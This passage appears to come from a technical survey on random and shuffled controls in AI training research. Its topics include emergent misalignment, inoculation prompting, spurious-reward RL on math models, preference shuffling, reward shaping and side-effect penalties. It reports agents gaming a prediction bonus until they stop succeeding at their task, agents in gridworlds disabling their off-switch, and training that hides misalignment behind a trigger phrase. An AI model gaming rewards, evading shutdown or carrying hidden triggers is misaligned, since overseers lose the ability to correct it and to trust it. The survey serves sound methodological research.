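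Other harmless datasets suggest that the kind of strangeness matters. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) found that training models on unusual tastes caused misalignment, while training them on popular tastes did not. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* used helpful answers rewritten with swear words, after two AI models had screened out anything else objectionable. Crude language and provocative tastes may suggest a speaker who would also misbehave in other ways, and mysticism may not. If so, the profanity and unusual-taste datasets still have the relevant content, and the mystical one is the better placebo. But these are small, informal experiments, and nobody chose the datasets to test this explanation.

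### Prompts added during training

In the original study of emergent misalignment, changing only the prompts prevented the effect. Models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Inoculation prompting turns this into a method. The researcher adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious assistant", and leaves it out after training. As with preventative steering, the reasoning is that if the prompt already accounts for the malice, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

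The structureless version adds an irrelevant instruction of the same length, perhaps that the assistant likes jazz. This could also work, because the sentence appears in every bad example and the model may learn to behave badly only when it is present. A test without the sentence would then find few bad answers, but the training would have installed a trigger. Domingues and colleagues cite 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues showing that some interventions do hide misalignment behind such triggers. Both versions therefore need tests with the added sentence, without it, and with similar sentences that were not in the training data.

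An irrelevant sentence also fails to match how much the model has to learn. A prompt that asks for malice makes malicious answers less surprising, so the loss starts lower and the model has less to learn, whereas a sentence about jazz doesn't have this effect. The starting loss that Bostock recorded would show how large the difference is, and stopping the jazz run once its loss has fallen by as much as in the malice run would remove much of it.

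## Training on random rewards and shuffled preferences

A structureless control in reinforcement learning can assign rewards by coin flip, giving each answer 1 for heads and 0 for tails without checking whether it is correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. This was 74% of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers.

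### Group-based training, step by step

The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs only a score for each answer and no worked solutions:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. Shao and colleagues used 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r, normally 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group.
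4. It raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in the others.
5. It limits how far each token's probability can move before the model writes new answers.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change.

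The limit in step 5 depends on the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each token, GRPO maximises

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where clip(…) replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With the usual ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

### Why a coin flip should teach nothing

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. With coin flips, every answer also has the same chance of a reward, so the expected advantage of each answer is zero. Let ∇ρ be the change in the weights that raises a token's probability fastest. Because the coin ignores the answer, the expected update without clipping splits into a product:

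E[A·∇ρ] = E[A]·E[∇ρ] = 0.

If most of a model's answers are correct, then most of the randomly rewarded answers and most of the randomly penalised ones are correct too, and the two effects cancel. A high share of correct answers therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

Even when the expected update is zero, individual updates can be large. The weights take a random walk, so one run can end up much better or worse than it started.

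### A likely and an unlikely token

Clipping breaks the cancellation once some ratios fall outside the clipping range. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 questions, then trained on these 1,024 answers in eight updates of 128 each. Every ratio is 1 at the first update, but each update changes the probabilities, and by the later updates some ratios are outside the range.

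A positive advantage stops having an effect once ρ is above 1.2, and a negative one stops once ρ is below 0.8. Above the range only downward pushes remain, and below it only upward ones. Shao and colleagues compare two tokens:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when the model wrote the answer | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Only upward pushes below | 0.68 | 0.016 |
| Only downward pushes above | 1.02 (impossible) | 0.024 |

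Now suppose updates happen to raise the likely token's probability to 0.95 and the unlikely token's to 0.03. The likely token's ratio is 1.12, so further updates cancel out on average and it keeps its gain. The unlikely token's ratio is 1.5, so further updates can only lower its probability. Over many updates, this should strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

### Habits that help and habits that don't

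Shao and colleagues tried several other rewards on the same model, which scored 49.4% before training.

| Which answers got the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct ones | 29.1 |
| Ones that matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Ones that matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Any with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. The effect also varied within the Qwen family. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of the mathematics model began to improve only after about 100 steps of random rewards.

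The paper traces much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. The model couldn't run the code, so it also made up the output. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase would have raised the score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

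Making the Qwen model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code doesn't fully explain the gains from training, because the Qwen model still improved on MATH-500 by as much as before when the researchers rewarded only wrong answers that contained no Python.

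### The disputed starting score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the untrained models' scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official and standardized results. They found that most of the papers had tested the untrained models in a way that made them look much weaker than they were. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly.

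The appendix to *Spurious Rewards* shows how easily this can happen. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% with its default prompt, 63.2% with a prompt from another paper, and 68.8% when a paragraph of Latin placeholder text preceded the question. The placeholder text is a structureless control for prompts, and it beat every meaningful prompt in the comparison. (Not every meaningless prompt helped, so this one benefits from selection.) The choice of starting score changes the gains a great deal:

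| Starting score | Gain from random rewards | Gain from true rewards | Share reproduced by the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.4% | 21.4 | 29.1 | 74% |
| 63.2% | 7.6 | 15.3 | 50% |
| 68.8% | 2.0 | 9.7 | 21% |

The content-specific gain is 7.7 points in every row because it is the difference between the two trained models' scores, so the starting score cancels out. Including a random-reward arm therefore partly protects a paper against a badly measured baseline. Without that arm, readers would attribute 29.1 points to the true reward, although a better prompt also provides much of that gain.

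Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that putting the questions into Qwen's official chat format sharply lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training came from the model adapting to the format.

### Does clipping explain the gains?

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. Random rewards then gave no reliable improvement, and the model's average confidence in its tokens stayed roughly constant instead of rising. But two of these methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which alone could have prevented a gain. In the third, which switched clipping off, results varied greatly between seeds, and some runs reached high scores.

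Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO with RLoo and REBEL, two algorithms designed to follow the true average update. On random rewards, RLoo and REBEL kept the Qwen model's performance flat, while GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. The researchers also built a toy problem with two equally good options, in which GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start. So the bias towards initially more likely outputs exists even without language or mathematics.

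Clipping may not cause the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same main settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping declined. Without clipping, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its training then became unstable and its score collapsed.

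Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This ratio is weak evidence because the ordinary part has no consistent direction under random rewards, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates, like the random gradients described earlier. A consistent part one-seventeenth as large would match that total after roughly 17² = 289 updates, and 300 training steps with eight updates each come to 2,400. The improvement in unclipped runs is stronger evidence. It suggests that a model can gain from random rewards without clipping, even though clipping can strengthen habits.

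### Memorised benchmarks

Another possible explanation is that random rewards only make the model better at recalling test problems from its training data. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2.0% correctly. MATH-500 problems, often with their solutions, were almost certainly in Qwen's training data.

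To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the same model on them. Accurate rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems that mostly disappeared on the 10-step problems. Reversing the rewards made performance collapse.

This experiment changed more than whether the model had seen the problems. Long calculations with decimals need different skills from competition mathematics, and the reward had to give partial credit because the model almost never got every digit right. Two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, provide a closer comparison. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 10.2 points and true rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model, the gains from random and other substitute rewards largely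 vanished, ranging from −0.4 to 4.5 points. With only 30 questions a year, small differences mean little, but the drop is consistent with the contamination account. It is also consistent with a milder version in which the model had practised similar problems without seeing these exact ones.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall during training on spurious rewards. But it treats questions that the model went from getting wrong to getting right as having leaked into its training data, so it can suggest how recall might work but not how much of the gain comes from recall.

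### Do stronger models lose less?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to models that are already good at the task. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, true rewards give those n answers a combined excess of n(G − n)/G over the group average. With random rewards this excess averages zero, so the expected loss is n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 answers are correct, 3 when 12 are, and 0.94 when 15 are.

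The distilled Llama model, which was already strong, improved when trained on random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve similarly. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on harder competition problems, its score fluctuated with little improvement. The researchers conclude that contamination can't explain the gains, but they also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher. If the small Qwen model was contaminated too, as it may have been, the comparison shows that contamination isn't enough to produce a gain, but not that a gain is possible without it.

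Another problem is that the formula is symmetric. The loss is also 0.94 when only one answer in 16 is correct, so by this formula very weak models should be as safe as very strong ones. The account explains why strong models have steadier training curves better than it explains why the curves go up, because a smaller loss compared with true rewards is no reason for a model to improve.

### What a model can already reach

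In the most recent account, Mao and colleagues argue that the result depends on the model's reachability. They define this as the best expected performance that a given kind and amount of training can achieve from the model's current state.

One experiment compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and the other from soon after training moved to a more selective mix of data. Each version wrote a set of answers to arithmetic word problems. Both versions then trained on each set with identical random rewards, so any difference in their results on the same set must come from the models themselves.

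| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting accuracy | Best of 16 runs | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from both sets. This is evidence against Chen and colleagues' account, which attributes all the gains to the quality of the answers. Leaked test questions also can't be the full explanation, because the problems were synthetic.

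Another experiment used random rewards and also replaced the questions with random tokens. The model, a later checkpoint, scored 20.5% on real problems before this training. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5% when the prompt kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, but every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23% when the whole prompt was random. The instruction contains no problem or answer, but it apparently makes the model produce mathematical reasoning, which the random updates can then strengthen by chance.

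### Mean gains and best runs

The 80.0% in the table comes from one run. The mean gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, or 72 points in total, and the best run accounted for 66.5 of them. The other fifteen gained about 0.4 points each on average. When the later version learned from its own answers, the gain was less concentrated, and the fifteen runs besides the best one still gained nearly 12 points on average.

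Choosing the best run also brings back information about the correct answers, which random rewards were meant to remove. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no such information provided that nothing else in the procedure depends on the answer key, but picking the highest-scoring of 16 runs does depend on it. The best run shows that training can reach the weights needed for 80% from the starting point, but only the mean across runs, which the definition of reachability uses, shows the expected effect of random rewards.

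The same caution applies to their larger claim. They propose using random-reward training to probe a model for unused abilities. Unlike the labelled probes that Hewitt and Liang examined, this probe can't learn the task from its labels. They use it to describe three stages in OLMo-2's development. After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither true nor random rewards helped. By the end of pre-training, true rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random ones by 4.3. Soon afterwards, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average, because four of eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

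That last stage was unstable. Across twelve checkpoints from the later phase of training, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. There is good evidence that some models can improve a lot without informative rewards, but the evidence for a lasting stage in which they generally do so is weak.

Reachability also describes the effect more than it explains it. Mao and colleagues leave the mechanism open, saying that the model may only be learning to choose words that lead more reliably to correct answers. This would fit the results for prompts and code, where the models already had the ability. Habit, recall and format could all contribute, in proportions that differ between models.

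### What this means for papers with a new reward

Many papers propose a reward that needs no answer key, such as agreement with the model's own majority answer or the model's confidence. They often test it mainly on Qwen models, where rewarding answers at random also works. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods on ten models. One rewards agreement with the model's majority answer, and the other trains on a single problem with its correct answer. Both worked on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, did little for the others. A paper that credits its gains to a new reward should therefore test several model families and use at least one benchmark newer than the models.

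A study should also include a random-reward arm with the same number of updates and several seeds. In the experiment with 16 runs, a researcher who ran the control once would most likely have seen almost no gain, but with bad luck might have seen 66.5 points. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* warns that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models that do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

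A random control can also show which part of a method is useful. *TR-ICRL* (2026) puts messages about rewards into the model's prompt instead of training on them. With spurious messages, Qwen2.5-7B did worse than with real ones but still better than without the method. The paper suggests that on hard questions, where the first answer is usually wrong, a message marking it as wrong makes the model try again. If so, some of the benefit comes from reconsidering the answer, regardless of the reward.

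Partly correct rewards still contain a lot of information, so a gain from noisy rewards doesn't mean that the reward is unimportant. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b, the strength of the learning signal is J = 1 − a − b. In one of the studies, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. When they reversed 50%, J was zero and the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, so tolerance to noise also varies between model families.

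### Shuffled preferences

Alignment training usually relies on preferences instead of correct answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs. The control for either method would randomly label one answer in each pair "better" and the other "worse".

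For DPO, we can work out what this control should do. Let m be the margin, a scaled measure of how much training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the original model. DPO minimises −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so it always benefits from a larger margin. If a share q of the labels is reversed at random, the average loss becomes

−(1 − q)·log σ(m) − q·log σ(−m),

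which is lowest at m = log((1 − q)/q).

| Share of labels reversed | Best margin |
|---|---|
| 0% | No limit |
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 30% | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.41 |
| 50% (fully shuffled) | 0 |

With fully shuffled labels, the best margin is the original model's, so training may barely change the model. In that case, the control can't test whether general disturbance would have improved safety. As with auxiliary targets, a large model could also memorise a fixed shuffle. A researcher could make the control informative by continuing training until the model's predictions have moved as far from the original's, in KL divergence, as they did with the real labels.

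Reversing every preference label is a useful additional control because it applies as much training pressure as the real labels, but in the opposite direction. If safety still improved, the benefit couldn't have come from the preferences.

### Evidence from alignment training

Experiments on alignment training provide less direct evidence on this question than those on mathematics. Several studies train on partly reversed preferences, mostly to test whether a modified loss can withstand them. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) trains models on corrupted safety preferences and tests them on clean ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also develop defences against reversed labels. With small changes, such studies could show how much improvement remains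 when the preferences carry no information. They would need to raise the share of reversed labels to 50% and report safety and helpfulness at that level for ordinary DPO.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model's safety judgements depend heavily on some preference labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the preference pairs behind those judgements. Altering a small number of these pairs made the judgements worse, and cleaning up the data made them better, in both cases without harming general chat performance. This is evidence against the idea that any preference data would do. However, the result concerns the reward model, and a language model trained on its scores could still improve partly for other reasons.

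*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) suggests how much of a safety gain might arise without a safety signal. One model was trained only to be helpful, and judges rated its answers more harmless than those of the model before reinforcement learning in 60.7% of comparisons. The full method, which also learned from safety preferences, won 82.1%. If 50% means no change, helpfulness training alone produced 10.7 of the 32.1 points, or a third of the safety gain. The paper attributes this to an overlap between helpful and harmless answers. Training on random rewards would test that explanation, because if it also produced a win rate of about 60%, the cause would be reinforcement learning in general and not the helpfulness signal.

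Noise can also replace the choice of which weights to train. *SafeEvo* (2026) updates only the parameters in what it identifies as a model's refusal circuit, and its control updates an equal number of randomly chosen parameters. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded less often when training targeted the circuit:

| Model | Refusal circuit | Random parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.48% | 20.28% |
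| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.32% | 19.81% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.35% | 12.58% |

The choice of parameters clearly contributes. Both versions learned from the same safety data, so the result doesn't measure how much the data's labels contributed.

The mathematics experiments suggest that random rewards could affect safety too. If training on noise strengthens common behaviour, a model that already refuses most harmful requests may refuse even more, and a random reward would look like safety training. A model that often flatters its users could likewise become more flattering. A random-reward test of an alignment method should therefore include a starting model that usually behaves badly, because strengthening its habits would make it worse, and only an informative reward should make it reliably better.

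## Reward shaping and side-effect penalties built from random rewards

Researchers often add a second term to a task's reward, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal or a penalty for breaking things. Randomizing the added term leaves the task's own reward in place, whereas the mathematics experiments replaced that reward with coin flips. For one family of added terms, a random version provably can't change which behaviour is best. One method for avoiding side effects builds its penalty from random rewards by design, rather than using them as a control.

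### Potential-based shaping

An agent learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end of a long task, so researchers add intermediate rewards. This is called reward shaping, and it can teach the agent the wrong behavior. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

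Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The researcher gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy stays the same for any Φ. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added term can make a worse policy look best, unless we assume more about the task.

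An invented example has three states and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. State 3 ends the task. From state 1, the agent can go straight to state 3 for a reward of 6, or go through state 2 for a reward of 0 on the first step and 10 on the second. The random potentials are Φ(1) = 4 and Φ(2) = −5, with Φ(3) = 0.

| Route | Original return | Added on first step | Added on second step | Return with shaping |
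|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 0.9 · 10 = 9 | 0.9 · (−5) − 4 = −8.5 | 0 − (−5) = 5 | −8.5 + 0.9 · 15 = 5 |
| 1 → 3 | 6 | 0 − 4 = −4 | | 2 |

Both returns fall by exactly 4, the potential of the starting state, so the longer route is still better by 3. The potential of each state between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

A random bonus without this form can change which route wins. If the reward for the direct step were 5 higher, the direct route would win by 11 to 9. In tasks that end, the final state also needs a potential of zero (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). With Φ(3) = 50, the direct route would win by 47 to 45.5. Bonuses at every step are especially risky because they can favour longer attempts or delayed endings (*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, 2026).

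A random potential is therefore a natural control for claims about learning speed. It adds a reward at every step without changing the goal, so if it speeds up learning as much as a carefully designed potential, the design didn't matter.

A random potential can still affect learning, though. In the example, the first step of the better route now gives a reward of −8.5, while the direct route gives 2 immediately, which could mislead an agent early on. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the starting estimates. A random potential therefore has the same effect as adding random numbers to those estimates. Starting estimates that are too low can make the search for a goal take exponentially long, so the average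 level of the potential matters as well as its spread. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to the potential can be enough to improve shaping.

### Random potentials on a swinging pendulum

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, ran this control on Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum that an agent has to swing up. The agent loses 1 point per step until it succeeds. The real potential measures how close the pendulum's energy is to its energy when upright. The controls were ten random polynomials, each used in five training runs.

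| Added term | Average return over training | Return at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | −147.8 | −84.4 |
| Energy potential | −91.3 | −84.5 |
| Energy potential, one mass wrong by 100% | −90.8 | −89.1 |
| Random potential, matched by range | −195.3 | −132.7 |
| Random potential, matched by step | −162.2 | −99.1 |

The energy potential clearly helps, and its advantage doesn't come simply from having some reward at every step. But the random potentials did harm on average, so comparing the energy potential with them exaggerates its benefit. It gained 56.5 points over no shaping, 70.9 over the step-matched controls and 104.0 over the range-matched ones.

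The two controls differ because the energy varies a lot across states but changes little from one step to the next, and no arbitrary polynomial does both. Matching the range made the random bonus about five times as variable from step to step as the real one. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael explain that they avoided fitting the random polynomials to the energy by regression because the two are unrelated, so the fit would have shrunk each polynomial to almost a constant and left the control with no strength.

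The random potentials also ended with worse scores, although they can't change the best policy if the final state is handled correctly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes that practical agents may not reach that policy in a reasonable time. A lower final score is therefore not evidence that the added term changed the goal.

The wrong-mass potential is arguably the most informative control in the table. It shows that the potential must resemble energy to produce the gain, but does not have to be physically correct. Comparisons with random polynomials could not have shown this.

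### Preserving the ability to pursue random goals

A designer who rewards a robot for reaching a goal may forget to penalise it for breaking things on the way. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the agent also has a set of auxiliary goals, and it pays a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, define Qᵢ(s, a) as the reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i by taking action a in state s and then doing its best at that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

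R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

The denominator puts the penalty on a common scale. For example, reaching the goal ends the task and reduces every Qᵢ to zero, so the fraction is 1. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the agent gets 1 − λ in total, and with λ above 1 it never finishes.

Turner and colleagues gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1 for each auxiliary goal. They tested AUP in five small gridworlds, where the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt or block a pallet on its way to somebody. An agent that planned ahead with AUP got the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary agent did so only in the vase and pallet gridworlds.

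With the crate, about five random goals were enough. A simple model shows why so few can work. Suppose an action permanently cuts the situations the agent can reach from ten to five. A random goal loses value if its best situation was among the five lost, which has a probability of 1/2. The chance that none of five random goals loses value is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The goals don't need to involve crates, because losing options affects so many of them. Turner and colleagues likewise attribute their result to correlations between the values of different goals.

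Random goals give no extra weight to the options people care about, and they cover only what the agent itself could do. *Be Considerate* (2021) points this out for a related method, which rewards an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks. The agent might receive no penalty for a harm that only limits somebody else's options.

### A null for a method that is already random

AUP's goals are already random, like the vector in RMU, so replacing them with noise would change nothing, and a structureless control has to remove something else. Turner and colleagues' variants suggest that AUP's success depends on comparing each outcome with doing nothing. With the same kind of random goals, an agent that compared outcomes with the starting state blocked the pallet, and one penalized only for losing ability disabled its off-switch. Relative reachability, an older method, uses the states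 that remain reachable instead of random goals. It failed in two of the five gridworlds, but Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with their way of making the comparison.

A suitable null would charge the agent as much as AUP does, but without regard to what its action changes:

1. Compute the AUP penalty for every action in the current state.
2. Keep the penalty for doing nothing at zero.
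3. Shuffle the other penalties among the remaining actions, with a new shuffle at every step.

On average, every movement in a given state then receives the same penalty. This control tests whether AUP works just by making the agent less active. It would probably fail the crate test, because the ordinary agent's direct route pushes the crate into the corner, and a penalty for moving gives the agent no reason to take a longer route. It might pass the off-switch test, where staying passive is the best outcome. A second control could also penalize doing nothing, which would remove the incentive to stay passive but encourage the agent to finish quickly.

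The control would be most useful in SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for creating or removing certain patterns and measured how much they disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored. They used a single auxiliary goal. In the main version, it was the output of a network trained to compress the game screen into one number. In the other, it was a random weighted sum of the screen's contents. The table compares each version's side effects with those of an agent without a penalty.

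| Task | Goal from learned network | Random weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | 28% | Little improvement |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About 100% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Slightly worse than the learned network |
| Create patterns, with random spawning | 39% | 52% |

The goal in the main version was random only in the sense that nobody chose it for the task. It came from a network trained on the game, and it worked better than the more random version everywhere. In the last task, the random sum also earned as much reward as the learned goal. (One sentence in the paper describes it as doing extremely poorly there, but the reported results and the discussion contradict this.)

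The penalties may have had different strengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the network learned. In the listed settings, λ is 0.001 for the random sum but rises from 0.001 to 0.1 for the learned goal. The SafeLife version also doesn't divide the penalties by anything that would put them on a common scale.

Reduced activity is another possible explanation. At high λ the agent stopped moving entirely, and an agent that stays still disturbs little. In the first and last tasks, however, AUP agents earned more reward than unpenalised ones, so passivity can't fully explain the results there. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty might act as a shaping reward, which shuffled penalties of equal size would also help to test.

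### Random targets as a measure of novelty

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, also uses randomness by design. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks with repetition, so the agent gets it as a bonus for exploring. The random network's outputs can be meaningless because the bonus only has to reflect how unfamiliar an observation is. A structureless control should break the link between the bonus and unfamiliarity, for instance by giving each bonus at a different, randomly chosen time.

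This fixed target also avoids a weakness of older curiosity bonuses, which rewarded errors in predicting what would happen next and could trap an agent in front of a television showing static. But a novelty bonus isn't potential-based, so it can change what the agent learns. On Acrobot, the novelty bonus raised the average return to −118.1, an improvement about half as large as the energy potential's. With five runs, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael could not clearly distinguish this result from that of using no bonus.

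A novelty bonus can outperform one based on the task instructions. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used vision-language models to reward agents for following written instructions in three games. In Minigrid, a navigation game, agents trained with two versions of this reward scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 for no bonus and 55.5 for a novelty bonus. The models often rewarded behaviour that did not follow the instructions, and these false positives did more harm than missed rewards.

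How much a novelty bonus helps also depends on the agent. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), a bonus helped three memory architectures in a task with rare rewards but made little difference to two others.

### Shuffled bonuses for language models

Language models get bonuses for suitable length, correct format, style and progress through a solution. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), each bonus also gives the model something new to exploit. Controls are uncommon. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trains a model on a judge's probability estimates and includes a random-reward arm. It remarks that few papers show their reward caused the improvement.

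Group-based training makes a random bonus harder to design. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a bonus that is the same for every answer cancels out, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves. The bonus has to vary within the group, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can make the bonus far too strong. If four answers all fail and one of them gets a random bonus of 0.1, its advantage is +1.73, the same as with a bonus of 0.001.

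*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports this problem in agents that do household tasks in a text-based game. The agents got a small bonus whenever their predictions of the next observation improved. The bonus could total at most 0.1 per attempt, compared with 10 for success. It resembled potential-based shaping, but the theorem did not apply because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions. At coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, agents learned to predict almost perfectly while their success rate fell to about zero. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to its level without the bonus.

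Wang also tried a noise bonus with matched variance and concluded that variance alone does not explain the collapse. The agent must also be able to game the bonus, which it can't do with noise. A random bonus can therefore look safer than the real one for a reason unrelated to its strength. (When Wang turned the predictions into an auxiliary loss instead, meaningless targets did at least as well as real ones.)

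To test a length bonus, a researcher could shuffle the bonuses among the correct answers to each question, and separately among the incorrect ones. This would preserve the size of the bonuses and any tendency for correct answers to get more, and remove only the remaining link between bonus and length. The same control would suit *CDE* (2025), which gives a model a capped bonus for answers it found surprising.

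Shuffled and random controls are easier to find for methods that weight each token in an answer by how much credit it deserves. *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the update from one answer into the average weight times the average token update, plus a second part that depends on which token gets which weight. Giving every token the average weight removes the second part exactly, while shuffling the weights removes it only on average and therefore adds noise to each update.

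This noise can matter. *GAW-PO* (2026) learns weights for the tokens of rejected answers in preference training. Its learned weights beat random ones by 3.36 points but uniform ones by only 2.09, so over a third of the gap with random weights may come from harm done by the randomness. On a programming test, the learned weights beat random ones by 21.47 points and uniform ones by 12.95.

*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) tested reversed weights, replacing each weight w with 2 − w. On logic puzzles, the reversed version did about as well as ordinary GRPO, while the original weights did better. The gain therefore depended on the direction of the weighting, not just on the weights being unequal.

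## Which controls a paper should report

The controls a paper needs depend on what it claims.

| Claim | What the paper should report |
|---|---|
| The method works | The untreated model and a simple rival, on test data that played no part in choosing the method |
| It works because of this content | All of the above, plus several draws of a structureless version at equal dose |
| It works through this concept | All of the above, plus tests that separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it |

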